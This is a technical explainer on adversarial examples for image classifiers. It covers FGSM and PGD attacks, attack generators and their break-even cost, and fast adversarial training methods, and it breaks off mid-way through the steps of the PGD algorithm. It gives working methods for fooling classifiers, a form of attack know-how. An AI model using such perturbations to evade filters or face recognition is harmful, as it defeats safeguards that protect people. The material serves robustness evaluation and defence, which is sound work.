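# FGSM and PGD, and how faster attack generators are measured against them

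## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and two ways to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the textbook case, a photograph looks the same to a person after the change, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now mislabels it. According to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers had found this weakness in simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to produce adversarial examples for neural networks using gradients.

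Attackers want such inputs to get past a filter or a face-recognition system. Developers also want them, often in large numbers, to measure a model's worst-case performance and to train the model on its own failures. The standard tools are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones, usually from several random starting points. Both start from scratch on every input, and strong versions of PGD are slow. An attack generator is a second neural network, proposed as a faster alternative. It is trained once and then turns any input into an adversarial example in one or a few quick passes. Its usefulness depends on how much weaker its attacks are and how many inputs an attacker must process before the computation saved exceeds the computation spent on training.

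### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common test collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into ten probabilities, one for each class, and picks the class with the highest.

The loss, L(x, y), is a single number that measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

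The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. In training, those numbers are the network's weights, and the developer changes them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the sign of each slope shows whether slightly raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient efficiently.

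### How much the attacker may change

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an input. Without a limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Most work on fast attacks caps the change to any single input value. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change δ, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values can change at once. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the result must still be an image.

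Goodfellow and colleagues justified the cap by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. Budgets in practice are larger. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) allowed 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of the full range on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them after a change that large. The cap is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Two attacks are comparable only if they use the same norm and the same ε.

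With the budget in place, the attack becomes a well-defined problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated finding the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss as the inner part of a larger problem. The outer part is to choose network weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average, which is adversarial training. FGSM, PGD and attack generators are all used to attempt the inner part.

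The loss is itself a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is a wrong label. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees an error and a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes. One attack can therefore reach a higher average loss than another and still cause fewer misclassifications.

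### What the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises people who test defences to first state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The perturbation budget specifies the capabilities. For knowledge, NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model fully, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most query it. Standard FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradient for every image.

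Generators fall between the two classes, and Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "semi-whitebox" for them. The attacker needs the target model, including its gradients, to train the generator, but can then attack new images without access to the model.

In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the target's gradients, so they build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that the target makes the same mistakes. This is usually weaker than a white-box attack. One of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks, so a generator's score in one setting is a poor guide to PGD's score in the other.

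### Robust accuracy is always an upper bound

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every δ within the budget. Checking every δ is impractical, because at 8/255 each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended models, notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

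Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still labels correctly. Suppose that a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and that an attack then causes it to mislabel 4,000 of those. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 50%. The true figure cannot be higher, because the attack has demonstrated those 4,000 failures, but it may be lower, because another attack might succeed on some of the remaining 5,000 images. A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark of defended models, warns that a poor step size or too few iterations can make a model look more robust than it is. Certified methods, which prove that no permitted change alters the label, give a lower bound, though often a very pessimistic one.

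Attack success rate measures the same results from the attacker's side, but researchers calculate it in different ways. The attack above succeeds on 4,000 of the 9,000 images that the model classified correctly before the attack, or 44%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of about 100 attack implementations, uses all test images instead and counts an image the model already gets wrong as a success requiring no change. The same attack then scores 50%. The two figures agree only if the model makes no mistakes on clean images.

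Averages can also hide what attacks achieve together. If two attacks each fool a model on 30% of the images, but never the same ones, the higher success rate is 30%, yet an attacker who can use both fools the model on 60%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued that testers should take the model's worst result on each image before averaging. By that standard, a generator with a lower overall success rate than PGD may still improve a test if it fools the model on some images where PGD fails.

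### Searching for each input, or training once

PGD solves each image as a separate problem and carries nothing over from one image to the next. The alternative is to train a model to predict the solutions to a family of similar problems, which spreads the computation over all of them. Amos (2022) calls this "amortized optimization" in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*.

Finding the best δ for each image is a separate problem. The generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) within the budget. Its developer trains it to increase the average of L(x + G(x), y) over the training images, which doesn't require examples of the best δ. The gradient passes back through the target model into G, but only G's weights change. After training, G produces a perturbation in one pass, without a search for each image.

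A trained model can be much faster than a standard optimiser. In an example from Amos involving a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images of digits, the trained model took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems, while a standard optimiser needed 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality.

The price follows from a short argument. Take any generator that obeys the budget, and any image xᵢ with label yᵢ. The perturbation G(xᵢ) is one of the permitted choices of δ, so it cannot do better than the best permitted choice for that image:

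L(xᵢ + G(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ max over δ of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

This holds for every image, and hence for the average over n images. It also holds for every generator, including the best one:

max over G of (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + G(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

The argument still works if one replaces the loss with a score of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so no generator can fool more images than a perfect search with the same perturbation budget. A generator with a budget of 16/255 may well fool more images than a perfect search limited to 8/255.

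The amount by which a generator falls short of the right-hand side is its amortisation gap. Imagine two images, A and B, and a perturbation δ. Adding δ to A gives a loss of 3 and subtracting it gives 1; for B it is the other way round. A search per image reaches 3 on both. A generator so crude that it makes the same change to every image reaches 3 on one and 1 on the other, an average of 2, and its gap is 1. A generator that can tell A from B closes the gap. (On real networks even the crude version can do surprisingly well: NIST describes work that found a single small perturbation capable of causing errors on most images.)

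The term comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018), which measured the gap in image-compressing networks like those in Amos's example, where one shared network replaces a separate optimisation for each image. For the simplest model, the gap was 1.34 units of log-likelihood on MNIST, 4.22 on a harder collection of clothing images, and 37.47 on a simplified CIFAR-10, where it made up most of the total error of 52.22. A larger shared network cut the first two figures to 1.11 and 3.09. But those measurements come from training images, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too expressive a network does worse on new ones. The numbers don't transfer to attack generators, which solve a different problem, but the findings give reason to expect larger gaps on harder images and to test generators on unseen images.

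A generator can nevertheless beat PGD. The upper bound in the inequality is the true maximum, which PGD only tries to reach, so either method may find the higher loss. Mądry and colleagues, who made the case for PGD, conceded that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst example, and that their experiments did not rule out isolated peaks of much higher loss. Amos gives one reason the trained model sometimes does better, that training adapts it to one narrow family of problems, but still expects amortised methods to fall short of standard algorithms where accuracy matters most.

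Suppose PGD reaches an average loss of 5 and a generator reaches 4. The amortisation gap is then at least 1, and may be larger because the maximum may be above 5. If the generator reaches 6 instead, PGD has missed the maximum by at least 1 on average, probably because it was run with too few steps or restarts.

### Counting the cost

A forward pass runs an input through the network to get an output and a loss. A backward pass runs from the loss back to the input to get the gradient. FGSM needs one of each per image, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) notes that for large networks even the single backward pass can take up most of the computation. PGD needs one of each for every step of every restart, so 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points take 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes per image. Doldo and colleagues estimate that testing a model on ImageNet,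 a large photograph collection, with 1,000 steps and no restarts takes as many passes as 100 rounds of training on ImageNet. The simplest generator needs one forward pass through itself and none through the target.

Cinà and colleagues count passes instead of iterations because some attacks run restarts or inner searches within a single iteration. They allow each attack 2,000 passes per image, the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary steps. Counting passes works well for comparing gradient attacks, but passes through a generator and through the target aren't directly comparable because the two networks may differ greatly in size. Measuring seconds per input puts both on one scale, but the result depends on the hardware, the batch size and the code. In AttackBench, two closely related iterative attacks from different software libraries each made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per CIFAR-10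 image, yet their recorded runtimes were 692 and 282 seconds.

The generator's training time still has to enter the account. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) does this with a break-even point, the number of attacked images after which the generator has repaid its training:

N = training time / (seconds per input for the gradient attack − seconds per input for the generator), rounded up.

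In a hypothetical case, training the generator takes two hours (7,200 seconds), PGD takes 0.5 seconds per image and the trained generator takes 0.01. Then N = 7,200 / 0.49, or 14,694 images, so one run over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would not save enough time to make up for the training. If the tester runs PGD from five starting points, at 2.5 seconds per image, N drops to 2,892. A new target model generally requires a new generator and another two hours of training. If the gradient attack is as fast as the generator, which is a real possibility with FGSM, the generator never makes up its training time.

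The formula also leaves out attack strength. Suppose that in the invented case PGD fools the model on 90% of the images and the generator on 60%, and that the model makes no errors without an attack. The generator then produces 60 working adversarial examples per second, while PGD, from a single start, produces fewer than two. The generator is the better choice for someone who needs many adversarial examples and doesn't care which images they come from. But someone measuring robust accuracy would report 40% with the generator and 10% with PGD, and the 10% is the better estimate however much time the generator saves.

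## The fast gradient sign method, and training with it

One of the first methods for finding adversarial examples in neural networks was slow because it ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, for many rounds on each image and needed new gradients every round. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this search with a formula that needs one forward and one backward pass.

The saving matters most in adversarial training. A tester attacks each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once, perhaps with a few restarts. Training for 100 epochs (passes through the 50,000 training images) takes five million adversarial examples, each made against the current version of the model.

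### Deriving the step

Close to a given image x, the loss changes almost linearly with the perturbation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th input value. The attacker cannot influence L(x, y), so only the sum matters. Each δᵢ appears in one term of the sum, and the ℓ∞ cap restricts each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way, the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Written for all the values at once, this is the fast gradient sign method:

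δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the list of slopes. The attacker then cuts back any pixel that has left the valid range.

The formula ignores how steep each slope is. Take two input values with slopes 0.9 and −0.1, and let ε be 0.1. FGSM moves the values by 0.1 and −0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The longest permitted step along the gradient itself moves them by 0.1 and about −0.011, for a rise of 0.091, and leaves most of the second value's allowance unused. An image has thousands of values, many of them with small slopes, and there the waste adds up. (Under a cap on the Euclidean length of δ, the gradient's own direction would be the best one.)

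Real loss functions are curved, so the formula is usually an approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best permitted perturbation if the gradient is constant within the budget. The guarantee still holds if the gradient's components change in size but keep their signs, because the loss then rises all the way to the corner that FGSM picks.

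Logistic regression meets this condition. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model computes a score w·x + b, with one weight per pixel, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The image affects the loss only through the score, and the loss grows as the score moves in the wrong direction. The most damaging perturbation is therefore δ = −εy · sign(w). It moves the score the wrong way by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case loss is

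log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

A developer can minimise this expression directly, without running an attack. The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print is correct only for y = +1. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar closed form for linear classifiers with any decreasing convex loss, but with budgets shaped like an ellipsoid instead of a box.

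### Many small changes, one large shift

The same linear model shows why changes that people barely notice can have large effects. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. A logistic model that gives the correct label a probability of 99% has a score of about 4.6 in its favour. The attack lowers the score to −5.2 and the probability to about 0.5%.

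Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel. With all weights at 0.05, the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × √784, or 0.35. The attack's effect grows with the number of inputs, while the noise's effect grows only with the square root of that number, so the difference widens for larger images with the same cap on each pixel.

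Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain adversarial examples. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. In their account, designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easy to train. If that is right, a perturbation derived from a linear approximation should fool deep networks too.

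On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a 99.9% error rate on a softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one output per class. On a maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, the error rate was 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM. Since FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the remaining 1% is its true robust accuracy. FGSM is not exact for the maxout network, so the remaining 10.6% is only an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy.

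Those models had no defences and the budget was large, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. On harder images, a single step can miss many adversarial examples. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/256. Its accuracy was 57.31% under FGSM and 1.32% under ten-step PGD.

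### Training on FGSM examples

With L-BFGS, adversarial training had been too expensive to explore properly. Goodfellow and colleagues could now compute a new perturbation for every image at every update of the weights. They trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y).

Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and two networks trained that way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

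The 17.9% measures resistance to the attack used in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) recount in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM-trained models were no longer robust once attackers took several smaller steps instead of one. In their own version of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the classifier had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

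Part of the trouble can come from "label leaking". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, credit Kurakin and colleagues with discovering it in 2016. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. The simplest example is logistic regression, where δ = −εy · sign(w), so every 3 receives the same pattern and every 7 receives its negative. A flexible network trained on such images can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the digit. It then scores well on FGSM examples but is no more robust to an attack that leaves a different pattern.

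The usual remedy is to compute the gradient with the model's predicted label, as Wang and Yu did when preparing FGSM examples for one of their comparison models. The perturbation then depends only on the image and the model, so it adds no information about the correct label beyond what the image already contains.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A second failure is a sudden loss of robustness during training, which Wong and colleagues called "catastrophic overfitting". Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, that they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought the model had become twice as robust.

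Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so one step had raised the loss nearly as much as many steps could. To see what changed, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured "gradient alignment", the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch.

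The collapse is related to how FGSM is derived, because training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at one corner of the permitted region, the one the gradient's signs point to. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because the loss surface changes so that the signs point to a harmless corner while other corners remain dangerous. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although the model is no more robust.

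Very small networks collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at a budget of 10/255. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so this is one way collapse can happen but may not be the usual one.

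### Getting more from each gradient

PGD training avoids most of this but requires much more computation. With seven PGD steps per image, each update needs seven backward passes for the perturbation and one for the weights. Plain FGSM training needs two in total.

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues reduced the number of backward passes per weight update to one with "free" adversarial training. One backward pass computes most of what both gradients need, so they used it to update both the perturbation and the weights. They repeated this several times, typically eight, on each small batch of images and cut the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor. Each new batch started with the perturbation from the previous one, even though its images were different.

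YOPO ("you only propagate once") reduces the computation in PGD. Because the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, YOPO can take several steps that update only that layer's calculations and reuse the gradient from the layers above. However, its advantage over careful tuning is doubtful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that ordinary PGD training with two well-chosen steps produced more robust models than methods like YOPO did with the same number of PGD steps.

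Free adversarial training took about as long as PGD training when Wong and colleagues gave all the methods the same modern recipe, with lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. They timed how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An epoch took 13 seconds with free training, 25 with FGSM and 105 with seven-step PGD, almost exactly in proportion to their one, two and eight backward passes. But free training needed 80 epochs and PGD only ten, so both took about 17.5 minutes. FGSM needed 15 epochs and took 6.3 minutes.

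### A random start

The FGSM training that finished in 6.3 minutes used a random starting point and a step slightly longer than ε. Wong and colleagues had asked why models trained with free adversarial training resisted PGD attacks when models trained with FGSM did not, although both methods take full-sized single steps. They suspected the starting point, because free training begins each step from an earlier perturbation, while FGSM begins from the unchanged image. So they moved every pixel by a random amount of at most ε, took one gradient step from there, and clipped each pixel's total change to at most ε.

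With a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy depended heavily on the starting point and the length of the step. A step of 8/255 from the unchanged image gave 0.00%, as before. From a random point, a step of 8/255 gave 44.01%, a step of 10/255 gave 46.06%, and a step of 16/255, which always reaches the edge of the budget, gave 0.00%.

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their evidence is good for MNIST, where they used networks small enough for exact verification, which doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. They proved robustness at ε = 0.1 for 96.8% of test images after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Their evidence for CIFAR-10 is weaker. The 46.06% from FGSM training matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but Mądry and colleagues used a different network and a weaker test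 attack. When Wong and colleagues trained with PGD under their own recipe, they got 50.69%.

They estimated that the original PGD training would take about 4,966 minutes on their hardware, while their FGSM training took 6.3. Most of the reduction came from the new training recipe and network, which alone cut PGD training to 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with FGSM then made training about 2.8 times faster.

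The random start also did not remove the cause of the collapse. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255. Longer training also still led to collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start postponed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

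Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because the model saw more varied perturbations, including some inside the permitted region as well as at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety made almost no difference.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. The perturbation is shorter because some pixels begin on the wrong side and never reach the edge of the budget. At 8/255, with a step of 10/255, its average length is about the same as if every pixel had moved by 7/255. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full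 step. They stopped all three runs early, before a collapse could ruin the model. This is strong evidence for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 6/255, however, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not collapse. This may be chance, because the experiment took too much compute to repeat with many random seeds.

A shorter step has the drawback that the model never trains on the strongest perturbations within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed GradAlign, which keeps the full step and penalises the network for bending. It adds a multiple of this quantity to the training loss:

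1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)),

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. With it, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse even at 32/255. But the developer must now differentiate through a gradient, and training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. A simpler remedy, which *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, is to switch to PGD when a collapse begins and return to FGSM once the model has recovered.

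### The FastAT benchmark

By 2026 there were dozens of proposals for fast adversarial training, and researchers had tested them on different networks, with different schedules and sometimes with extra training data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, published in April, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in a single codebase. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Every method used the same optimiser, batch size and image augmentation, and none could use outside data. They ran each method three times and kept the version of the model that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images.

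They measured robust accuracy with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and recorded GPU time and memory. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and training time for ten of the methods.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 minutes | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 | 19.77% | 476 |
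| PGD | 44.33% | 116 | 17.04% | 476 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 | 10.20% | 255 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 | 19.88% | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 44 | 19.55% | 187 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 | 17.87% | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 | 18.79% | 136 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34% | 33 | 13.51% | 138 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 32 | 16.33% | 135 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 33 | 14.87% | 135 |

The best single-step methods change the starting point or the training loss. FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, starts with gradient information saved earlier in training. N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than ε. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises the model when its predictions change under noise.

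Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. How well this holds depends on which PGD result is used for comparison. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final model. Pan and Yao say that they applied it to every method, yet they list PGD with and without it as separate entries, 6.16 percentage points apart on CIFAR-10. If the single-step methods also used averaging, the fair comparison is with averaged PGD. None of them beat it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was ahead by 0.11 points, about the size of the variation between runs. It is therefore safer to say that LIET is nearly as robust as PGD and takes about 40% of the time than to say that it is more robust.

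The choice of test attack also affects how the methods rank. On CIFAR-10, LIET beat averaged PGD 55.97% to 54.17% under 50-step PGD but lost by half a point under AutoAttack. Another method, SSAT, scored 51.46% under 50-step PGD and 38.33% under AutoAttack.

Plain FGSM reached 37.28% here, compared with the earlier 0.00%, probably because Pan and Yao saved the best version of each model, which has the same effect as stopping before the collapse. Wong and colleagues had also stopped plain FGSM training early and got 38.86% under PGD. Other results still show the instability. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs, and another method, ELLE, had one of 25.27, which suggests that at least one run failed badly. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 and very poorly on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign was stable, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD.

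### Generators in place of gradient attacks

None of the methods in the benchmark uses a trained generator, but researchers have used generators in adversarial training since at least 2017, when *Machine vs Machine* described training a classifier against an "attack network" and found that learned attacks differed qualitatively from gradient attacks. Researchers train the two networks together, updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it. Because the generator keeps adapting to the classifier, it never has to restart training when the classifier changes. The generator's results have depended heavily on whether it receives the classifier's gradient as an input.

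Jiang and colleagues compared three designs on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The first generator saw only the image. The second also received the gradient of the loss at that image, the same information that FGSM uses. The third repeated this once, with a new gradient at the perturbed image. They tested the resulting classifiers with 20-step PGD:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
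|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Generator with one gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 618 |
| Generator with two gradients | 85.35% | 54.32% | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 1,311 |

The classifier trained against the image-only generator withstood that generator's attacks but had no robustness to PGD. The other two generators gave better results than PGD training and took roughly half to three-fifths as long per epoch. The PGD accuracy for CIFAR-10 comes from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so that comparison is not controlled. On CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD model themselves, the order was the same, with 23.75% for PGD, 28.67% with one gradient and 31.03% with two.

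The 20-step PGD attack used for testing was somewhat weak. With 100 steps, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 51.17% to 47.72% for the classifier trained against the one-gradient generator, and from 54.32% to 52.12% for the classifier trained against the two-gradient generator. Jiang and colleagues also measured each generator's strength directly by using it to attack the classifier trained against it. The one-gradient generator reduced accuracy to 49.68%, so it was stronger than 20-step PGD and weaker than 100-step PGD. The two-gradient generator reduced accuracy to 52.71%, within 0.6 points of 100-step PGD.

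These generators are fast only compared with PGD. An epoch with the one-gradient generator took 5.8 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, whereas FGSM training takes about twice as long. Jiang and colleagues did not include an FGSM-trained classifier in their main comparison, and the better single-step methods came later, so it is unclear whether the generator's extra training time brings any benefit that a good random start would not.

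Wang and Yu got much better results from a generator that takes only the image as input. Their classifier tended to overpower the generator, so they updated the generator five times on each batch of images before updating the classifier once, and added a term to stabilise the training. On CIFAR-10 the classifier had 91.08% accuracy on clean images and 44.28% under ten-step PGD, against 75.30% and 41.16% for a PGD-trained model. On MNIST it did worse than PGD training, with 87.09% against 92.92%.

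The evidence for the CIFAR-10 result is weak. Wang and Yu write that the PGD-trained model is more accurate under PGD, which contradicts their figures. When they repeated the training with four other generators, robust accuracy was between 33.38% and 37.70%, lower than with PGD training every time. Their strongest attack was ten-step PGD, a weak test for a model that combines such high clean accuracy with apparent robustness.

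In the same study, a generator that was strong against an undefended classifier had almost no effect when its images were transferred to a defended model. Trained to attack the undefended classifier, it cut accuracy from 91.59% to 6.08%, compared with 57.31% for FGSM and 1.32% for PGD. Even a generator that received only the correct label, and so could produce only ten fixed patterns, cut accuracy to 11.17%. But when Wang and Yu transferred the stronger generator's images to a PGD-trained model, accuracy fell only from 75.71% to 75.52%.

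Later work mostly supports giving the generator a gradient. *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier* (Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud, 2023) compared four kinds of generator input on CIFAR-10, and the two that included the sign of the gradient gave the most robust classifiers. The classifier tested most thoroughly kept 45.28% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, almost the same as under 100 steps. The paper did not include a PGD-trained model for comparison, and accuracy on clean images dropped from about 81% with ordinary training to around 70%.

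*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) warns that a generator which receives only an image or its gradient may overfit, and that training both networks on cross-entropy alone produces weaker perturbations. It adds a term that rewards varied attacks. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), however, reports that the adversarial loss of classifiers trained against a generator converged to that of PGD-trained classifiers on every dataset tested. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) keeps the iterative search and trains a small recurrent network to choose its steps.

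Zhao and colleagues also saw a milder version of the problem that affects FGSM training. As they extended training from 100 to 300 epochs, the classifier's accuracy rose under FGSM and slipped under PGD. They suspect the generator had settled on the FGSM direction and the classifier had learned to resist perturbations in that direction in particular.

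## Projected gradient descent with random restarts

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and follows it to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a short step, then recomputes the gradient at the new point and corrects its direction. PGD raises the loss, but it is called descent because optimisation usually minimises functions, and raising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

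Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described the forerunner of PGD, the basic iterative method, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It starts at the unchanged image, moves every colour value by 1 (on the scale from 0 to 255) at each step, and clips the result to the budget ε. They ran it for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This was enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it produced stronger attacks than FGSM at budgets below 48.

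Mądry and colleagues kept the small signed steps and the clipping, but started from a random point instead of the original image. They then repeated the attack from other random points.

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of restarts R. For an image x with label y, the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for every input value. This list is the starting perturbation δ.
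2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α to the entries of δ where the slope is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
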